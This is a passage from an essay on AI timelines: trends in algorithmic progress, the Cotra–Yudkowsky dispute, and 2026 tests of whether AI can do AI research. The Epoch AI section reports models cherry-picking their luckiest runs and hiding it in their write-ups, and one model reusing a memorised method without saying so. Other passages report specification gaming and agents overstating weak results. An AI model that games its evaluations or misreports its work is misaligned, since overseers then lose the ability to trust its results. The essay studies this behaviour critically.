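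It also explains how a few irregular inventions can produce a smooth curve. The computing power of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, measured algorithmic progress rises every year even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with a plain transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

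Forecasters who count algorithmic progress separately from growth in computing power, as Aschenbrenner did, may therefore be too optimistic about what happens if computing power stops growing, because part of the algorithmic progress would stop too. But the same result weakens the claim that AI needs frequent breakthroughs. If one architecture from 2017 kept yielding larger gains for six years as developers scaled it up, progress didn't depend on the next breakthrough arriving by a particular time.

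The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the estimate of how the LSTM scales would change the 352-fold figure a lot. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in each direction, the two main ideas still accounted for most of the gains. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and colleagues. Many small improvements could make up the difference, including better training data, which they did not test.

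### What reasoning models did to the trend

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, the year before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the change from conventional to reasoning models brought about the same gain as using ten times more computing power in the first stage of training, although reasoning models also cost much more to run. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a tenfold gain equals about 27 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. That is a big step for a single technique, but far too small to count as a jump in AI Impacts' sense.

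The trend has become steeper. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time for two years from Claude Opus 3's four-minute horizon in March 2024 would have given a forecast of 43 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, about 17 times longer. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. That was a few months before o1 came out, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, although estimates of when a trend changed can easily be off by that much.

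A single tenfold gain would have raised the curve once without changing its slope. But two years after o1, horizons were still doubling about every four months, probably in part because developers kept shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. If so, some of the speedup is temporary.

A proponent can point out from this episode that forecasters who knew nothing about reasoning models would have done well to extend the trend, and would have erred only by being too cautious. A critic can reply that the trend continued because researchers found reasoning models, and that it might have flattened if they hadn't. Both can be right, since the proponent's point is about how reliably inventions have arrived and the critic's is about what happens when one doesn't. We can't directly measure how much difference o1 made, because we can't observe 2024 without it.

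The disagreement is about whether the next invention will resemble earlier ones. METR's record begins in 2019, two years after the transformer, so every model in it is an LLM. The inventions that the trend has continued through are all on the lowest rung of the ladder, as changes to how developers train or use LLMs. If AI needs only more inventions like these, the record is directly relevant. But it contains no successor to the LLM, so it can't confirm Alexander's claim that progress would continue at the old rate after such a change. The efficiency record goes back to 2012 and includes the arrival of the transformer, but that is only one example.

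### Yudkowsky against Cotra's forecast

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra tried to predict when people would build "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, without knowing how they would build it. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, based on biological quantities such as the amount of computation a human brain performs and the amount that evolution may have used to produce it. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. *Biological Anchors*, one of Alexander's posts on the dispute, reports her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

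Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked this forecasting method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the computing power AI needs depends on the algorithm, so nobody can know the figure before they know the algorithm. In his view, brains and artificial networks use computation so differently that what one needs is no guide to what the other needs. If a new AI technique replaces the current one, a curve based on the current one can no longer be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and got a date of about 2010.

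Yudkowsky accepted that people could predict AI would arrive eventually, since brains prove that the problem has a solution. He doubted that they could predict when. People had foreseen aircraft and nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone got the year right until the invention was about two years away, and often not even then. This is close to premise 3 of the new-paradigm objection, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite practical conclusion from most critics, expecting AI sooner than Cotra did.

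Cotra's defenders replied that her report doesn't assume people will build AI with the methods of 2020. It asks when those methods would be enough. Suppose they would be enough by year C, and some unknown better method would work by year N. AI then becomes possible in whichever year comes first,

min(C, N),

which is never later than C. A new invention can bring the date forward but can't push it back. On this reading, a forecaster can extend the trend and treat the result as a rough upper limit, however unpredictable the new paradigm is.

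Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He argued that if better methods are likely to arrive first, the date by which the old methods would have a 50% chance of success is too late, and a forecaster who knows this should name an earlier one. Cotra's report already allowed for gradual improvements in algorithms, but it had no way to estimate how much computation a different kind of algorithm would save.

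So far, Cotra's forecast has missed in the direction Yudkowsky expected. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But he also thinks the assumptions her contemporaries challenged mostly held up, including that scaling would work. No successor to deep learning upset her calculation. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computing power every two to three years, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated eight months. She underestimated the pace of ordinary inventions, which is a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky described.

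The upper limit is a good answer to Yudkowsky because he and Cotra disagreed mainly about how soon AI would come. It doesn't answer LeCun, who thinks that no amount of computing power would turn an LLM into a human-level mind. If he is right and the same is true of every other existing method, year C never comes. The date of AI is then N, and Cotra's curve puts no limit on how late N can be.

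## Whether present methods are reaching a limit, and whether AI can find their successors

LeCun's claim that no amount of computing power would turn an LLM into a human-level mind is partly testable, and there was a good deal of evidence on it by late 2026. There was also evidence on whether LLMs that fall short of a human-level mind could still be good enough at AI research to invent their own successors. If they could, a singularity would still need a new paradigm, but people would not have to find it.

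### The AAAI survey

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked 475 people whether scaling up current AI approaches was likely to yield AGI, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question was broader than some of the coverage suggested. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but "current AI approaches" also includes the rest of deep learning. The question was narrow in another way, because "scaling up", taken literally, leaves out new training techniques, the lowest rung of the ladder. Hardly any trend-based forecaster thinks scaling alone is enough, so someone could agree with the 76% and still find *AI 2027* plausible.

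The 76% is also a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will fail. If those respondents gave scaling a 20% chance of success on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. That would be a good reason to doubt that scaling is enough, but failure would still be far from certain.

According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, about 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies, so only about 90 came from the sector that trains the largest models. Academics have less financial stake in LLMs, which may make them more impartial, but they also see less of what the companies are doing.

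The survey is old for this field. AAAI published it in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning model. TechSpot wrote in its article on the results that the best models' performance had plateaued. Over the following year, the length of the longest tasks that Anthropic's models could complete half the time rose from an hour and a half to 12 hours.

### The abilities said to be missing

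The AAAI report also drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder, they thought current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and lacked humanlike memory of past events. They also saw large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Other critics add learning from few examples and inventing new concepts to the list of weaknesses.

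The complaint about planning is now the weakest, because AI can finish many software projects that take a person a working week. But AI still lacks good judgment about a whole piece of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

AI has made some progress on learning from experience. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou had models play a board game ten times. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and they improved almost as much as people did. Companies normally fix a model's parameters before release, so these models presumably learned by keeping a record of earlier games. That may be enough for ten games but not for the years over which a person keeps learning in a new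 job.

Some apparent learning by AI agents may not be learning. SnipVote (2026), a daily digest of AI news, has AI-written summaries of a test in which agents gain experience over several rounds. One agent nearly doubled its share of correct answers, but the evidence it cited failed to support up to 41% of them. For more than half of its newly correct answers, the agent cited only old evidence, so it may have guessed them or remembered them from training.

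Driving is the standard illustration of learning from few examples. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of new drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has driven over 100,000 times as far. This overstates the gap, because Waymo's cars also drive to carry passengers, not only to learn. Waymo's system also isn't an LLM. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, where nobody explains the rules, so it is no longer true in general that AI learns slowly, though it still seems true for physical skills.

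The evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or telling it the rules. Its internal activity still came to represent the board. In a more recent study, which Transformer also describes, a model learned to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but its internal map was full of nonsensical routes, a flaw that might go unnoticed until a road was closed. So predicting text can produce a world model, but good predictions don't guarantee a coherent one.

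### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that LLMs will ever invent anything truly new. Cao compares an LLM to a net that has small holes however densely you weave it. In Cao's view, an LLM can recombine what it has stored but can't add new concepts, because its structure and parameters no longer change.

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks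 every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified it as correct.

Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that the startup Physical Superintelligence also used AI that month to prove a conjecture about quantum computing. He thinks it is "rapidly going from remarkable to unremarkable" for computers to extend human knowledge.

Even if Claude only recombined existing ideas, as it may have, that was enough to solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, so "it only recombines" is no longer much of an objection. Most human inventions recombine existing ideas too. The transformer, for example, used attention, a mechanism researchers had already added to earlier networks.

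But proving a theorem differs from inventing an AI method in two relevant ways. Riemann had already posed the question, whereas part of finding a new paradigm is working out which question to ask. Mathematicians can also use Lean to check, exactly and cheaply, whether each step of a proof is valid. Researchers can only test an idea for a new kind of network by training the network, which costs money and gives noisy results.

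Small experiments can even mislead. An idea whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, may look useless in a small test. An AI system that used many small experiments to search for new paradigms could therefore discard the right one.

The proof is therefore strong evidence that LLMs have the creativity to find a successor, but much weaker evidence that they have the judgment.

### Companies betting on other approaches

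Several companies are already working on successors to the LLM. The table gives the amounts that Transformer reports and places each approach on the ladder of novelty.

| Company | Led or founded by | Raised | Approach | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Over $1 billion | World models that predict abstract descriptions | 2 |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion | World models that generate interactive scenes | 2 |
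| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Over $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data | 2 |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | $310 million | World models | 2 |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | $13.5 million | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | 4, added to an LLM |

Silver led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind and now wants to build a system that learns everything from experience and play. His company doesn't have a product yet, but his project is the closest of these to the kind of system Byrnes expects.

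Existing world models are immature. Cameron calls today's general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes from a written description, but an AI agent can spend only a few minutes in one and can't do much more there than walk and jump. These models also need much more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and some startups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

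Unreasonable Labs' first demonstration is a reason to judge such claims carefully. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it produced a design for a layered lattice resembling a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got something similar that looked passable to them, though they admit they have no training in the field.

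The amounts in the table total about $3.3 billion. TechSpot cites an estimate that investors put more than $56 billion of venture capital into generative AI in 2024 alone. LeCun's complaint that everyone is digging the same trench is fair about where most of the money goes, but the alternatives are no longer short of funding. That funding does not show that they will work. AMI Labs' own chief executive predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to attract investors.

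The large companies are also looking for successors to present methods. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all work on world models. Some companies have started while LLMs are still improving, although Alexander had assumed they would have little reason to take such risks until LLMs stalled. Starting early should shorten the wait for a successor if LLMs do stall.

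Demis Hassabis recently said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. In the formula from Nielsen's argument, that makes *m*, the probability that present methods are enough, about 0.5. If a new paradigm has a 30% chance of arriving in time, the probability of human-level AI is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, compared with 30% when *m* is zero. A forecaster's estimate of how far present methods can go can therefore matter more than the estimate of when a new paradigm will come.

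### Epoch AI's invention test

If a new paradigm is necessary, AI might find it. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent new methods, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group chose a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

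Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with the ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next. The researchers then divided each model's gain by SDPO's gain over the same starting point.

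On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its technique made training much slower. With training time held equal, the part of its method that stayed within the rules achieved 15% of the gain. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. The best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average even if the method does nothing. The models wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

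Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. For them, the test measured whether they could carry out a known idea:

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the code it was given for the name.
- Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little.
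- Fable 5 took the test again with the text of the paper in front of it.

None of the models matched the published result. They had trouble making a good idea work, and one dropped it too early, so a lack of ideas is not the only thing holding AI back.

This is a problem for trend-based forecasts in particular, because they assume a steady supply of techniques like SDPO, which is on the lowest rung of the ladder, and here AI could not produce one by itself. A successor to the LLM would presumably be harder to produce.

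This comparison is demanding, though, because Epoch AI picked a human success, and most human attempts at a new training technique fail and go unpublished. The result would be more informative if human researchers had also tried the task with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO.

A few failed runs also can't rule out a low success rate, and a low rate might be enough for a company. Suppose one run in fifty produced a technique as good as SDPO. There would be a 90% chance that five runs all failed, but a 95% chance that at least one of 150 runs succeeded. A company with 10,000 GPUs could finish 150 runs in 45 hours. It would have to repeat the runs with the best results to find out which were lucky, and it could not trust the models' own reports. Nobody knows whether the true rate is close to one in fifty.

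Other tests had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect let several models do research on their own without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a narrower task, in which models modify a small image-recognition network to make it train as fast as possible. Fable 5 beat the best known solution, but it also stood out for exploiting loopholes in the task.

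### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that, unlike Epoch AI's task, a computer could not score. They gave an AI agent the research questions of two human teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Members of each team then graded the agent's paper on their question as conference reviewers would.

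Kirgis and colleagues explain that one question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, along with $3,000 for its own thinking and additional computing power for experiments.

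The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first hypotheses closely resembled those of the human teams. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

According to the logs, both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They spent less than half their money. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, who noticed many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

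These are failures of judgment, the skill a search for a new paradigm would need most. The researcher has to recognize dead ends, decide how much evidence is enough, and stay with an ambitious idea when the first results are poor.

This result should be read with caution. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are among the study's authors, so the result fits views they already held. But such motives don't apply to the agents' own AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

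The software around a model can make a test understate what the model can do. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of the ARC reasoning tests rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found nearly all the same failures. Neither test included the models released in the autumn.

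### How much of its own development Claude does

The companies' own figures give a more favorable impression. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's more detailed figures, from June, are easiest to understand in terms of its employees' levels of responsibility. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, those with more experience receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

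| Level | Measurement | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out specified tasks | Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% |
| Finding a way to a goal | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% |
| Judging what to do next | How often Claude's next step beat the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% |

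Claude does most of the work on the first level. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The second figure relies on another copy of Claude to judge whether a session succeeded. An experiment from April is better evidence. It tested how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

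The agents designed all those experiments themselves, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's result. The results may differ because the standards of comparison did, as two people's work over a week is easier to beat than a successful published paper. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

For the third level, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the two choices and judged Claude's better in 64% of cases. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so this result does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The sampling error on each figure is about eight percentage points,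 so the rise from 51% is encouraging for proponents but not firmly established. The test also covered only the next step in a project, which is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

OpenAI's figures show the same division of labor. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organization. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* adds that Sol did this from a fairly vague instruction. Sol was doing real AI development, but with methods that OpenAI already had.

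METR's inspection of Anthropic supports this reading. According to Globaia, METR found that progress sped up mainly because AI helped researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

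Anthropic argues that AI would greatly speed up progress even if it never developed good judgment, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research would be twenty times faster. That may be about right for improving LLMs, but choosing a direction is probably a much larger part of the search for a new paradigm. If it were half the work, AI could at most double the speed, cutting Alexander's median wait for an advance as big as the transformer from nine years to four and a half.

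### Results that would favor each side

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that improve themselves. These systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at finding more. Wen concludes that existing studies do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

The most direct evidence would come from a series of tests like Epoch AI's, each based on a new paper. If the share of the human gain that models achieve rose from 15% toward 100% over a few generations, critics could no longer say that AI only carries out human ideas. If that share stayed low while scores on engineering tasks kept rising, critics would have good evidence that invention is a separate ability that present methods don't supply. Testers will have to keep finding papers newer than the models' training data, which was already a problem for Astra and Fable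 5.1.

Proponents would have a stronger result if AI invented a successor to the LLM and a company built its leading model on it. Critics could fairly say they had been right about LLMs. But premise 3 of their argument, that nobody has evidence to predict when a new paradigm will arrive, would be much weaker, because forecasters could measure how fast the AI systems that invent paradigms were improving.

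The strongest evidence for the critics would be if time horizons stopped growing while computing power continued to rise, or if a system like LeCun's or Silver's overtook LLMs at work that LLMs had failed to learn. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity would be weak evidence that the method had reached its limits, as would a single disappointing model.

Outsiders may not see the most important results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complains in *When AI Builds AI* that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report because the information could help competitors. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained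 rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who read the public version of METR's report, thinks it already has.
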